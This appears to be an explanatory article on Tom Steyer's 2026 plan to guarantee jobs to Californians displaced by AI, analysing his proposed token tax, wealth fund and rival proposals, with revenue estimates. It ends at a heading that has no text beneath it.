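# Tom Steyer's 2026 plan to guarantee jobs to Californians displaced by AI

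## The plan and the campaign it came from

On 8 May 2026 Tom Steyer, a Democrat running for governor of California, promised that the state would guarantee a well-paid job with benefits to every Californian "impacted by AI". To pay for it, he would ask voters to approve a tax on companies' use of AI, at "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process. Some of the revenue would fund public projects that supply jobs in fields such as electricity, housing, wildfire prevention and care. The tax would also support a new state-owned investment fund. Steyer's campaign set out the plan in a four-page document, *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026).

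Steyer was 68 and had made his money in finance. In 1986 he founded Farallon Capital Management, a San Francisco hedge fund (a firm that invests large sums for wealthy clients and institutions). He left it in 2012, started NextGen America, a group that encourages young people to vote, and became one of the country's largest donors to climate causes. Austin (2026), in *Tom Steyer runs for California governor on class traitor platform*, put his fortune at $2.4 billion. He had run for president in 2020, spent $24 million on advertisements in South Carolina alone, finished third there and dropped out. The AI tax was to go to the voters, and Steyer had long experience with California's ballot measures. He had spent more than $62 million on them, some of it on a successful 2016 measure that taxed tobacco to pay for healthcare.

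Steyer was running to succeed Gavin Newsom, whose time as governor was ending. In California's top-two primary, held that year on 2 June, candidates of all parties share one ballot, and the two with the most votes advance to the November election even if they belong to the same party. At the end of March, two Republicans led most polls while Democratic voters were split among several candidates, and Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens* raised the possibility of a November ballot with no Democrat on it. Steyer published the job guarantee 25 days before the primary. He came third, behind the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton (Nieves, 2026, *Q&A*), and did not advance.

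### The terms

A job guarantee is a public promise that everyone in a defined group who wants a job will get one. A government can keep that promise by acting as employer of last resort, hiring anyone in the group whom no other employer takes on. The number of people who ask for work determines the number of jobs, and the budget has to adjust to match. This differs from an ordinary public works program, where a state that budgets for a thousand jobs repairing power lines would turn away the 1,001st applicant.

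AI models process and generate text and other data in small chunks called tokens, which are often parts of words. AI companies already count tokens because they commonly bill by them. Steyer's token tax would have taxed each token, or something close to it. He described what it would tax as a unit of data on one occasion and as a calculation on another.

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. According to a specialist writing in Fortune (2026), the basic purpose of these funds is to hold and invest government savings for citizens' present and future needs, under laws that set how money comes in and when it can be withdrawn. Steyer proposed one called the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund.

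### The five parts of the May plan

About half of the campaign's May document is an argument for acting. Steyer compared AI with the globalisation that took away the livelihoods of car and factory workers in the last century, and he warned of a new class of "Big Tech oligarchs". The other two pages contain five proposals, several only a few sentences long.

The plan starts with the token tax, which Steyer would ask voters to approve. The revenue would support the wealth fund, which would invest in infrastructure, clean energy and housing and help pay for healthcare, education and social services. In the same sentence, he called it a tax on "corporate AI use" and a charge on data that "Big Tech" processes, but those descriptions refer to different taxpayers. When a hospital chain uses a chatbot, the hospital chain is the corporate user of AI, while the company that runs the chatbot processes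 the data.

Steyer also promised to expand unemployment insurance, the weekly payments people receive for a limited time after losing a job. He gave only one sentence of detail and didn't specify whether he meant larger payments, longer-lasting ones, or payments to people who don't currently qualify.

The third part is a new state agency, the AI Worker Protection Administration. It would administer the investments that support jobs, protect workers from the misuse of AI, and ensure human oversight of it. Governments often keep such investment work separate from worker protection. The agency would also bring together union and civil society leaders, academics and technologists to adopt rules for AI at work. When Steyer described a similar rule-making effort two months earlier, he also included company leaders, but he left them out in May.

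The guarantee depends most on the next part of the plan, the California Jobs Initiative, which opens with the promise that every Californian affected by AI can still get a good job. Steyer would earmark money from the token tax for modernising the electrical grid, adopting clean energy, building and retrofitting housing, clearing vegetation that feeds wildfires, opening parks and expanding public services. He also proposed supporting jobs in healthcare, social services and education, which he believed AI could not replace, and spending heavily on training and apprenticeships. The initiative's stated aims are a stronger economic foundation, investment in communities and "beautiful, vibrant public spaces". These aims are reasons to choose useful projects, but they give little help in deciding which projects could employ a laid-off accountant.

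The document also describes two ways to spend the same tax revenue. In the passage on the tax, the revenue supports the wealth fund, which pays for infrastructure and housing. In the passage on the jobs initiative, the governor earmarks the revenue for infrastructure and housing directly. A state could do both, but it would have to decide how to divide the money, and a fund that saves for the future has less to spend on wages now.

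### Industrial policy

The last of the five parts is an industrial policy, a government effort to grow particular industries, usually through grants, tax credits, low-interest loans, land or promises to buy what a factory makes. Steyer named semiconductors, electric vehicle batteries and pharmaceuticals as sectors in which AI and clean energy could create jobs. He would recruit experts and direct the state's Office of Business and Economic Development to draw up strategies for sectors that support well-paid work.

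The campaign's press release for the plan, *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan*, was bolder. It added advanced manufacturing to the list of industries and said California would "aggressively grow" them, whereas the plan said the office would develop strategies. Neither text specified funding for this or which of the usual tools the state would use, though Steyer did earmark token tax revenue for the California Jobs Initiative.

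This was in one respect the easiest part to start, because the business office already existed and answered to the governor. A new governor could have ordered a strategy in the first week without waiting for a ballot measure. Turning the strategy into factories would have been much harder. Chip and battery plants take years to plan and build, are heavily automated, and use a great deal of electricity. Steyer himself told an audience in late May that the utility PG&E charged Californians twice the national average for power, and that the cost of housing and healthcare made it hard to do business in the state. He had plans to lower all three costs, but a manufacturer choosing California over Arizona in 2027 would have had to trust that those plans would work. Austin quoted John Myers, the California Chamber of Commerce's spokesperson, as saying that Steyer's promises would cost billions and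 drive investment out.

The token tax might also conflict with the industrial policy. Drug companies and chip designers tend to use AI heavily, and Steyer himself argued that advanced AI would help create jobs in their sectors. If the tax fell on corporate users, the companies the policy was meant to attract would have to pay it. A fraction of a cent per token might be too little to influence where companies build, but it would add up quickly for a company that processes billions of tokens, and nobody could calculate the bill without a specific rate.

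Even a successful industrial policy would do little to fulfil a job guarantee. A state can make a grant conditional on a number of jobs, a minimum wage or a quota of apprentices, but the company still chooses whom it hires. State funding for a battery plant does not entitle a 55-year-old who has lost a call-centre job to work there. The policy makes more sense as a way to broaden California's economy over ten or fifteen years, so that fewer people would need a guarantee.

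### What Steyer had already proposed in March

Much of this had appeared two months earlier in *Tom's AI Plan* (2026), which Steyer's campaign released on 4 March and which included the token tax and the Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund. That plan also covered data centres and electricity bills, children's safety online, and safety tests for AI systems before they go on sale. DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger (2026), in *Tom Steyer's tech and AI plan*, noted that he was the first of the leading candidates to offer details on AI. Steyer credited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the idea of putting AI wealth into a fund, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, with the idea of a token tax.

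In the March plan, Steyer also wanted to create "hundreds of thousands of new jobs that AI can't do" for care workers, teachers and counsellors, electricians, plumbers and construction workers, firefighters, truck drivers and bus drivers. The drivers are an odd choice, given that driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in San Francisco, and they do not appear in the May plan. The March plan did not promise a job to any particular person, so a governor could meet its target while many people who had lost work to AI stayed unemployed. In May Steyer turned the target into a guarantee for "every Californian impacted by AI" and added the new agency and the wider unemployment insurance.

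Steyer's position on cash payments also changed, though less clearly. In March he wrote that Californians want "jobs, not universal basic income", which is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Two pages later he promised that the wealth fund would deliver "direct dividends to Californians". A dividend for everyone also requires no work, so it would differ from a basic income only in its size, its regularity and whether people could live on it. The May plan doesn't mention dividends, but the campaign had not dropped them. *Tom Steyer Is Prepared to Take On the AI Billionaires* (Nichols, 2026) still quoted the campaign's promise of "cash dividends" on 29 May, so someone reading all the campaign's material that month could reasonably have expected a job, a cheque, or both.

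Steyer had also changed his emphasis when he spoke about the fund. At a public meeting in San Diego on 31 March, which Gizmodo attended, he argued that the public should own a share of AI's gains so that the state could pay to retrain people who were struggling to find work and "connect them to a real job". He was describing a placement service with a training budget, and he did not call it a "guarantee" until more than five weeks later.

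### Two readings of "guarantee"

That earlier way of talking continued after 8 May, and it makes the central promise hard to define. In the written plan, state investment in the grid, housing and care creates jobs that would otherwise not exist. Common Dreams (2026), reporting on the day of the launch, understood the plan to set aside some of the money for jobs for people who had lost employment because of AI. Steyer told WIRED, which broke the story, that California would be "the first major economy in the world" to guarantee such people jobs.

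On 26 May he gave a different account at a televised meeting with voters, *California Gubernatorial Election Town Hall 2026* (2026), hosted by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Zach Komes, an investor from Oakland, asked which specific policies would support workers through the change. Steyer answered that California already had many jobs to fill and that the question was whether people had the training for them. He proposed a "gigantic training program", run through the state's community colleges (public two-year colleges) with businesses and government agencies, in which each person would train "for a specific job at a specific wage at a specific time". He said "and we're guaranteeing", then broke off to explain how he would pay for it and never returned to what the state was guaranteeing. He did not mention the grid, the housing programme or the parks in that answer. Three days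 later, in the interview with Nichols, he spoke again of "real retraining to get people into real jobs".

If the guarantee means training, the state finds a vacancy, gets an employer to commit to it and prepares someone to fill it. This is better than the usual retraining scheme, in which people finish a course and then start looking for work. It would guarantee a job to anyone who got onto such a course, but the number of vacancies limits the number of courses. Steyer told the KQED audience that estimates of AI's effect on work ran from "huge" to "unbelievably huge". Near the upper end, employers would be cutting staff in many occupations at once, and vacancies would become scarce as the number of applicants rose.

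Public investment avoids that limit because it adds jobs, but it doesn't tie those jobs to displaced workers. Contractors who rebuild power lines hire qualified line workers, regardless of where they come from or what happened to their last job, and qualifying takes years. Unless the state reserved places for people displaced by AI, or made hiring them a condition of the contracts, the investment could create every job Steyer promised and those jobs could still go to other people.

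The two readings can fit together. Public investment would create jobs in building, care and energy, and the colleges would train displaced workers to fill them. This is probably the fairest account of what Steyer had in mind, since the May plan puts money for training and apprenticeships inside the jobs initiative. But it doesn't cover a former paralegal who completes the course and still can't find an employer who wants her. A state acting as employer of last resort would hire her itself. Steyer did not commit California to doing that in the March or May plans or in his answers at KQED, and he named no office where she could claim a job. His usual wording was also softer than the plan's title. He promised to guarantee that people "can still get" a good job, which could mean a right to one or only a labour market with plenty of them. He wrote of guaranteeing the job itself to the worker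 only once, in the sentence about California leading the world.

Guy Marzorati, moderating for KQED, told Steyer that talk of training reminded people of NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and of the promises that came with it to move workers into new jobs. He asked why people should not simply be given money. Steyer sided with the pope, who had just published an encyclical on AI and the dignity of work, against Elon Musk, who favoured cheques from the federal government. Steyer made a serious case that work gives people purpose. He did not explain why his retraining would succeed where the earlier kind had disappointed, although he had called the neglect of Midwestern factory workers one of the great policy failures of his lifetime.

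### What the campaign left open

Steyer's plans and press releases lack most of the figures and rules that a legislature would need to write the guarantee into law, though they include phrases that come close to supplying some of them.

| What a working scheme would need | The nearest thing in the campaign's documents |
|---|---|
| Tax rate | "A fraction of a cent" for each unit of data |
| Wage | "Good-paying", with no figure |
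| Rule on who qualifies | "Impacted by AI", with no definition |
| Number of places | "Hundreds of thousands" of new jobs, in the March plan and the May press release |
| Cost | None |
| Start date | None |

Some of these gaps are easier to excuse than others. Steyer said in San Diego that the details of the tax would have to be negotiated, which is true of any new tax. Nobody could know in 2026 how many people AI would put out of work, and the number of places under a true guarantee depends on that. The missing wage and eligibility rule are harder to excuse, because setting them requires no forecast. Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts set a wage of at least $25 an hour in her resolution for a federal job guarantee, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Once a wage is set, anyone can multiply it by a range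 of possible applicants to get a range of costs.

The 2026 guarantee came with no analysis comparable to the one Steyer published for his climate plan during his presidential run. He had commissioned Betony Jones, a specialist in climate and labour, to count the jobs in that plan, and published the result in *Steyer Releases Jobs Scoring Analysis of His Justice-Centered Climate Plan* (2019). Jones arrived at 46 million jobs over ten years, not counting jobs in the supply chain. One may doubt a total that large, but critics could check it because the analysis named her and stated her method.

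### Was he the first?

On 8 May, Common Dreams described Steyer's proposal for a wealth fund that AI companies would pay into, and that would finance jobs, as "a first for a statewide candidate". Steyer had already proposed the fund, the tax and the use of the money for "job opportunities" in March. The earlier date does not weaken his claim to have been first, but the report obscured that the new element in May was the job guarantee.

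Other statewide candidates had already come close to that. On 20 April members of the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party that often supports Democrats, adopted a national platform that included a jobs programme tied to union employment (Independent Political Report, 2026). The party launched the platform in Washington the next day. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) described the programme as the party's answer to job losses from AI. The party's list of supporters in *The Working Families Guarantee* includes three candidates for the US Senate: Julie Gonzales in Colorado, Charles Booker in Kentucky and Graham Platner in Maine. Gonzales said the jobs would be in green infrastructure and healthcare, much the same fields that Steyer chose. However, the party would pay for its platform by taxing the rich, with no special tax on AI. Mother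 Jones pointed out that the platform did not specify how the jobs programme would work.

Francesca Hong, a Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, had also moved before Steyer, with a plan for AI and work online by 1 May. Her announcement, carried by Urban Milwaukee (2026), promised longer unemployment insurance for workers displaced by AI and public money for their retraining. *Labor SHIFT*, by Francesca Hong's campaign, also proposed favouring bidders for state contracts who made a legally binding commitment to move workers into new roles when AI took over their tasks. That covers far fewer people than Steyer's promise, but it does identify who owes the worker a job.

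Whether Steyer's plan was the first of its kind depends on what "guarantee" means. If he meant retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, Hong had offered that a week earlier. If he meant public investment in jobs as a defence against AI, three Senate candidates had endorsed that in April. Steyer was, however, the first statewide candidate in this record to combine a guarantee for people affected by AI with a tax on AI to pay for it. Promising work to unemployed Californians goes back at least to 1934, when the novelist Upton Sinclair won the Democratic nomination for governor with a plan to employ them on idle farmland and in idle factories. Devin Murphy, who ran digital mobilisation for Steyer, was more careful than the headlines and called the proposal "one of the first serious plans" of its kind.

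Others soon proposed similar ideas. In late May Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed apprenticeships for young workers and wider unemployment benefits, funded by a tax on large corporations' use of AI. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* also reports that her rival Abdul El-Sayed wanted job guarantees for communities that accept data centres. That ties the guarantee to a place, so no one has to prove what caused a layoff. By September a federal bill proposed an excise tax on AI tokens. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists uses for the money close to Steyer's, including housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, but the bill would fund jobs only if AI caused mass unemployment.

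## The token tax

The token tax had to pay for nearly everything else in Steyer's plan, so the size of the job guarantee depended on how much California could collect. The state would have had to base the tax on token counts that AI companies make for their own purposes.

### How companies count tokens

When someone sends a request to an AI model, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The model processes them and generates its answer one token at a time. The provider, the company that runs the model, counts the input and output tokens. Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay by the million tokens, and output costs more than input. People who use a chatbot in an app usually pay a monthly fee or nothing, but the provider still counts their tokens because every token uses computing power.

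The provider therefore holds the only complete record of token use. Its customers see a total on an invoice, and any cloud company that rents it servers can see how much computing it did. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should give priority to token taxes, but acknowledge that a provider could cheat. Most text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so a provider could report a lower count. It could also leave out the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer, which the customer often doesn't see.

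Even honestly reported token counts are awkward to tax, because tokens have no standard size. Different companies' tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also changes when the sentence is translated. A flat charge per token could therefore tax a clinic more for working in Spanish than for doing the same work in English. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for each family of models and each language, so a state tax office would have to keep many rates up to date.

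The simplest way to collect the tax is for the provider to add it to the customer's bill and pass the money to the state, as a shop does with sales tax. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company act as an independent record keeper and check the provider in stages. It would first compare the reported tokens with its own logs. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the earlier stages work, so for now an audit would need the full access that AI companies are least willing to give. Some companies, including Google, both develop models and own the cloud that runs them, so they would have no independent record keeper.

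A provider that bills by the token has a reason to overstate its token count to customers and understate it to the tax office. A state auditor could compare the two figures, but this only helps where customers have paid by the token.

### Whose tokens?

Tom Steyer's campaign described the token tax in two ways in its May plan, as a tax on corporate use and as a tax on data processed by Big Tech. Later that month, Steyer gave a third description, telling Nichols that Californians should get a fee for "every calculation done by artificial intelligence". Taken literally, that would be a different tax. A large model performs billions of arithmetic operations to generate a single token, so even a minute charge on each operation would make AI unaffordable. Steyer was probably just explaining tokens to a general audience.

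The other two descriptions are both workable, but they would produce different taxes:

| Use of AI | Tax on corporate use | Tax on data processed by Big Tech |
|---|---|---|
| A law firm buys tokens from a large AI company | Taxed | Taxed |
| A law firm buys tokens from a small start-up with its own model | Taxed | Untaxed |
| A large AI company's staff use its own model | Taxed, but there is no invoice | Taxed, but there is no invoice |
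| A bank runs a freely available model on its own servers | Taxed, if the state can find it | Probably untaxed |
| Someone uses a free chatbot at home | Untaxed | Taxed |

If the tax left out AI companies' internal use of their own models, it would favour the companies Steyer wanted to pay it. Suppose an AI company opens a business that reviews contracts and runs it on its own model. The company would not pay the tax, but a law firm that bought tokens from it to do the same work would. A charge per token could in principle cover internal use, since the company can count those tokens too. A tax set as a percentage of the price could cover it only if the state assigned those tokens a price, because nobody buys them.

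The bank in the table uses an open-weight model, one whose trained settings the developer has published for anyone to download. The bank buys no tokens and receives no invoice. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a core problem for their scheme and suggest that governments might keep a register of advanced AI chips or monitor use through the hardware. California would find it hard to do either alone. A higher tax would give heavy users more reason to buy their own servers and avoid paying it.

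Congressman Greg Casar of Texas tried to close this gap in the federal token tax bill he introduced in August 2026. Under the bill, as his office described it in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax itself if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. This at least identifies who owes the tax, but the tax office would have to establish why the company adopted the model, and few companies will volunteer that they did it to save on wages.

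Free consumer use poses a problem for the tax because it consumes many tokens but brings in no revenue from users to pay it. If California taxed these tokens, providers could absorb the cost, show more advertisements, or give Californians less for free. Users such as students would notice reduced free service well before shareholders noticed an absorbed cost. Limiting the tax to Steyer's "corporate AI use" would avoid this problem but exempt a huge amount of activity.

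Neither description specifies where the use must take place. A tax on processing could be based on the location of the server or the company's headquarters, in which case a San Francisco provider would owe California money for serving a customer in Texas. A tax on use would more naturally be based on the customer's location. Irwin and colleagues prefer this approach because a provider can move its servers to a cheaper jurisdiction more easily than it can move its customers. The state constitution and federal law might also have limited California's options.

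### How small a fraction?

Customers buy tokens by the million, so a tax of "a fraction of a cent" per token can add up to a large sum. A tenth of a cent per token, for example, comes to $1,000 per million tokens. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens. That tax would have raised the price to $1,010, about a hundred times as much.

A tax that added 3% to the $10 price would be $0.30 per million tokens, or 0.00003 cents per token. That is also a fraction of a cent, so Steyer's wording covers both this tax and the larger one, which is more than 3,300 times as high. If a lawyer has a model summarise a contract using 3,000 tokens, the tax is $3 at the higher rate and less than a tenth of a cent at the lower one.

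The revenue follows from a short formula:

revenue = rate × tokens × share taxable in California × (1 − share lost to avoidance)

No official body publishes a count of tokens used in California, so estimates have to start from company announcements. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or 15.6 quadrillion a year (a quadrillion is a million billion). The estimate here assumes that Google's tokens are the only ones the state could consider taxing, that 4% of them belong to California, which is roughly the state's share of the world economy, and that a quarter of California's portion escapes the tax. That leaves 468 trillion taxable tokens a year. The table also assumes that customers don't cut back because of the tax.

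| Tax per token | Tax per million tokens | Addition to a $10 price | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $1,000 | 10,000% | $468 billion |
| 0.001 cents | $10 | 100% | $4.7 billion |
| 0.00003 cents | $0.30 | 3% | $140 million |

The revenue in the top row exceeds California's entire state budget, but the state would never collect it because hardly anyone would buy tokens at a hundred times the price. The tax in the middle row would double the price, so $4.7 billion is an upper limit under these assumptions. Most customers would tolerate only the tax in the bottom row. At the $25 an hour that Representative Pressley proposed for a federal job guarantee, a full-time job costs about $52,000 a year in wages. At that rate, $140 million would pay for about 2,700 jobs, not counting the cost of benefits, tools or supervisors.

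These rough figures could be too high or too low. Google's count dates from 2025 and leaves out every other company, so the true volume in late 2026 is probably much larger. But the count also includes a great deal of free consumer use, which a tax on corporate use would not cover, and many of the tokens are worth far less than $10 per million. Revenue rises in proportion to the number of taxable tokens, so ten times as many would raise $1.4 billion at the lowest rate, enough to fund 27,000 jobs.

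Steyer spoke of hundreds of thousands of new jobs. If that means 200,000, the wages alone would come to $10.4 billion a year. To raise that much from 468 trillion tokens, the tax would have to be about $22 per million tokens, more than twice their price. Steyer didn't claim that the tax would cover every job, and builders and hospitals would pay some of the wages from other income. Still, a small tax on that volume of tokens would not have supported a large public payroll, and Steyer also wanted the revenue to build up a wealth fund.

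### A share of the price instead

Steyer credited the token tax to Dario Amodei, but Amodei had suggested a tax on revenue. He told Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of the money an AI company makes each time someone uses its model should go to the government. Steyer's campaign acknowledged in March 2026 that Amodei's idea was for people to share in "a percentage of AI revenue", but by May the campaign was describing a fixed charge on each unit of data.

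A percentage tax has a practical advantage because companies already report revenue and accountants already audit it. The state would not have to define a token. The tax would also automatically exclude free and internal use, which may or may not be desirable. At 3%, each $1 billion of taxable sales would raise $30 million, so covering $10.4 billion in wages would require nearly $350 billion a year in AI sales to customers in California.

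The two designs also behave differently as AI gets cheaper. A fixed charge of $0.30 is 3% of a $10 price, 30% of a $1 price and three times a 10-cent price. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarised the objection that a fixed tax would become "confiscatory" as prices fell. It put the fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year for two years running.

A much slower fall would cause the same problem. Suppose the cost of having AI answer a difficult science question falls 13-fold a year, from 30 cents to 2.3 cents after one year and 0.18 cents after two. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, a tax of $0.30 per million tokens adds 0.3 cents. That is 1% of the cost at the start and about 170% two years later. The tax's share would rise less if the cheaper model also used fewer tokens, which is one way models get cheaper. But a legislature would still have to cut the tax many times over to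 keep it at 1% of the cost.

The newsletter also warned that revenue would collapse if the state did lower the rate in line with prices, but that doesn't follow, because revenue depends on total spending and people often buy much more of something when it becomes much cheaper. If prices fall 13-fold and use rises 13-fold, a percentage tax raises the same amount as before, and it raises more if use rises faster.

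Irwin and colleagues define their token tax as a percentage added to the provider's price, with 10% as an example. They argue that it is steadier than a tax on computing because a model that becomes twice as efficient still generates the same number of tokens, so the tax stays the same. This is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax falls once the provider lowers its price to pass on the saving. A legislature therefore has to choose whether the tax should keep pace with the amount of work AI does or with its price.

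Casar's federal bill would tax either the value of the tokens a company sells or its revenue from AI, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov gives the starting rates as 2% of token value and 3% of revenue. Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passes 5%. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar explained that he used two measures because companies define the token themselves and might redefine it if it were taxed. Steyer's "unit of data" could have been redefined in the same way. A provider that fit twice as much text into each token would have halved its tax bill.

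Amodei has since broadened the idea. In a June 2026 essay he suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The money would finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. By then he and Steyer agreed on who should pay but not on how to spend the money, since Steyer had told voters that Californians wanted jobs instead of a basic income.

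### Who ends up paying

The campaign titled this part of the plan "Making Big Tech Pay". A law can specify which company sends the money to the state, but who bears the tax depends on how buyers and sellers react to the price. In the textbook case, if a 1% rise in price leads providers to offer 4% more and customers to buy 1% less, customers bear four-fifths of the tax. Where providers compete hard and sell at close to cost, they have little profit to give up, so customers bear even more. A provider that has the market largely to itself may have to absorb more of the tax.

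Under a tax on corporate use, the customers are hospitals, banks, school suppliers and small businesses as well as large firms. They may in turn raise their own prices. Irwin and colleagues compare this to tariffs and say that who finally pays still needs research, so anyone who promises that Big Tech alone will pay is guessing.

The standard economic objection to taxing business use is that it causes waste. Suppose a hospital can have its consultations transcribed by AI for $1.00 each or by an older system for $1.02. With a 3% tax, AI costs $1.03, so the hospital keeps the older system. It spends two cents more per consultation than it would without the tax, and the state collects nothing. These small losses add up across an economy, which is why the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees argued in 1971 that governments should tax the goods people consume rather than the inputs businesses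 use to produce them.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply that principle to AI. They do see a place for token taxes, in a future in which AI has taken over much of the work but people still do most of the consuming. The reason is that governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. In their model, the most that a government can raise from wages, as a share of the economy, is

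(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of the economy when capital takes 40% of income, and less than 10% when capital takes 90%. A government in that position would have to find something else to tax, and people's spending on AI services would be a reasonable candidate.

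But Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI only when people buy it for their own use, and would exempt businesses. Irwin and colleagues agree, and their tax would exempt, for example, a chatbot that one business sells to another. Steyer's March plan would have done the reverse, taxing business AI use and sparing household subscriptions. This choice makes political sense, because a candidate who says that billionaires should pay would struggle to justify taxing a family's chatbot subscription. But it means that Steyer could not have cited the leading academic work on token taxes to support his own.

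### The case for taxing business use anyway

Some economists would accept a degree of waste to slow automation. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, has called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a remark the Cato Institute (2026) quotes with disapproval. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which found that when compensating people who lose out is costly, a government can do better by discouraging technology that replaces workers and encouraging technology that makes them more useful. Korinek and Lockwood add that similar reasoning applies to tokens.

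This is probably the best argument for Steyer's version, but a token tax doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. A nurse who uses AI to find a drug interaction pays the same per token as a company that uses it to close a call centre. The argument would also fail once human labour has lost most of its value. Korinek and Stiglitz found that steering technology stops working at that point, which is when a job guarantee would matter most.

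Bill Gates has made a related argument. Osmonbekov reports that Gates said the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and called for a tax on tokens and robots to rebalance it. Korinek and Lockwood provide some support for this. They note that when a firm can write off equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, the effective tax on the investment can fall below zero, a subsidy that no employer gets for hiring a bookkeeper. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* rejects the whole argument, including the claim that the tax code treats capital more lightly than labour.

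If the write-off is too generous, though, the direct remedy is to change it. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that favours higher taxes on wealth, recommends this, along with changing how capital gains and corporate profits are taxed. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* also reports the views of groups that seldom agree with the institute. The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes, wants to keep the write-offs but thinks taxing the resulting profits is the better way to share the gains from AI. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warned that a specific tax on AI would slow AI adoption and still do much less than supporters hope. They would instead revise how capital as a whole is taxed.

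A profits tax need not discourage any particular use of AI. If an AI transcription service is cheaper than a hospital's old system, the hospital can still buy it, and the state takes a share of the provider's profits. Economists most favor taxing rents, the profits beyond what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, because a company will carry on even if the state takes a large part of them. But rents are hard to tell apart from a fair reward for a risky investment, since the two look much alike in the accounts of a successful AI company.

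A state that wants money for wages next year still has reasons to hesitate before relying on a profit tax. A fast-growing company can sell a lot of AI and report no profit because it spends everything on the next model. Multinational companies can also move their patents and software, and the profits with them, to places with low taxes. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes a proposal from the tax scholar David Gamage to limit this by allocating business taxes according to where a company's customers are. The practical argument for taxing usage and revenue is that they are harder to hide than profit.

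Casar gave another answer when the New York Times asked why the bill did not tax profits. He said that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI use would grow as unemployment grew, so the money would arrive when people needed jobs. The link is looser than that, because AI use can soar without reducing employment if companies mostly use it to do things they could not afford to do before. A few cheap, efficient models could also eliminate a great many jobs. But the general idea is sensible, and Steyer could have borrowed it. With a fixed charge per token and no link to unemployment, revenue would have risen and fallen with AI use.

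Supporters also want the tax both to protect existing jobs and to fund public ones, and these aims conflict. A rate high enough to make employers keep their staff would lead them to buy fewer tokens, leaving less money for public jobs. Steyer needed the revenue, which points to a low rate. That would raise money steadily but save hardly any existing jobs, because employers wouldn't change their plans, and the arithmetic above suggests that it would have paid for a modest programme.

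AI companies have been more open to a token tax than one might expect. Anthropic said in its 2025 paper that taxes on tokens or computing deserve "serious study", even though they would directly reduce its revenue, but added that the paper's ideas were not necessarily its own positions. The paper lists these taxes among the measures for a moderate scenario, in which AI has already caused measurable job losses and lower wages. Steyer would have asked voters for the tax without waiting for evidence of such harm. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has gone further and offered to pay a 10% token tax.

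### A charge on layoffs in New Jersey

Troy Singleton, a Democratic state senator in New Jersey, wrote a bill that targets employers more directly. The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) contains two levies. Companies operating large AI computing facilities in the state would pay 5% of their gross revenue from the AI services those facilities supply. Firms with at least 100 employees that lay people off because of AI would pay an additional contribution based on the number of layoffs. Revenue from both would go into a state "AI Horizon Fund" for retraining, apprenticeships, clean energy and help for communities affected by AI development.

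The 5% levy has both a rate and a defined base, which Steyer's proposal did not. It applies to revenue from facilities within New Jersey, wherever the customers are, so a company could avoid it by serving New Jersey from Pennsylvania. The bill also seems to assume that the company operating the facility sells the AI, but AI developers often rent space in someone else's data centre, and it is not obvious whether either company would then owe the full 5%.

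The charge on layoffs comes closest to making employers pay for the consequences of replacing workers. Singleton left the amount to the state's labour department. An employer would have to file a form giving the date it deployed the AI tool, the date of the layoffs and the number of people displaced. The employer would be reporting the facts that determine its own charge, and it could always attribute the layoffs to something else, such as a weak market or a reorganisation. The bill sets fines of $1,000 to $2,000 for breaking its environmental and algorithm-testing rules, but not for failing to file the layoff form.

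A bill in the New York State Senate would instead impose a 2% surcharge on the business income of any corporation that dismissed more than a set number of employees, or substantially cut their hours, because of automation. Since the amount would depend on income, a very profitable company that replaced 200 people could owe more than a struggling one that replaced 2,000. That makes the surcharge better suited to raising money than to discouraging layoffs.

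A charge on layoffs would target job losses more directly than a token tax, since it would not apply to a nurse who uses AI to check drug interactions. But it would be much easier to avoid, because a company could stop hiring instead of laying people off, which has the same effect on a new graduate looking for work.

### Kelly's three taxes

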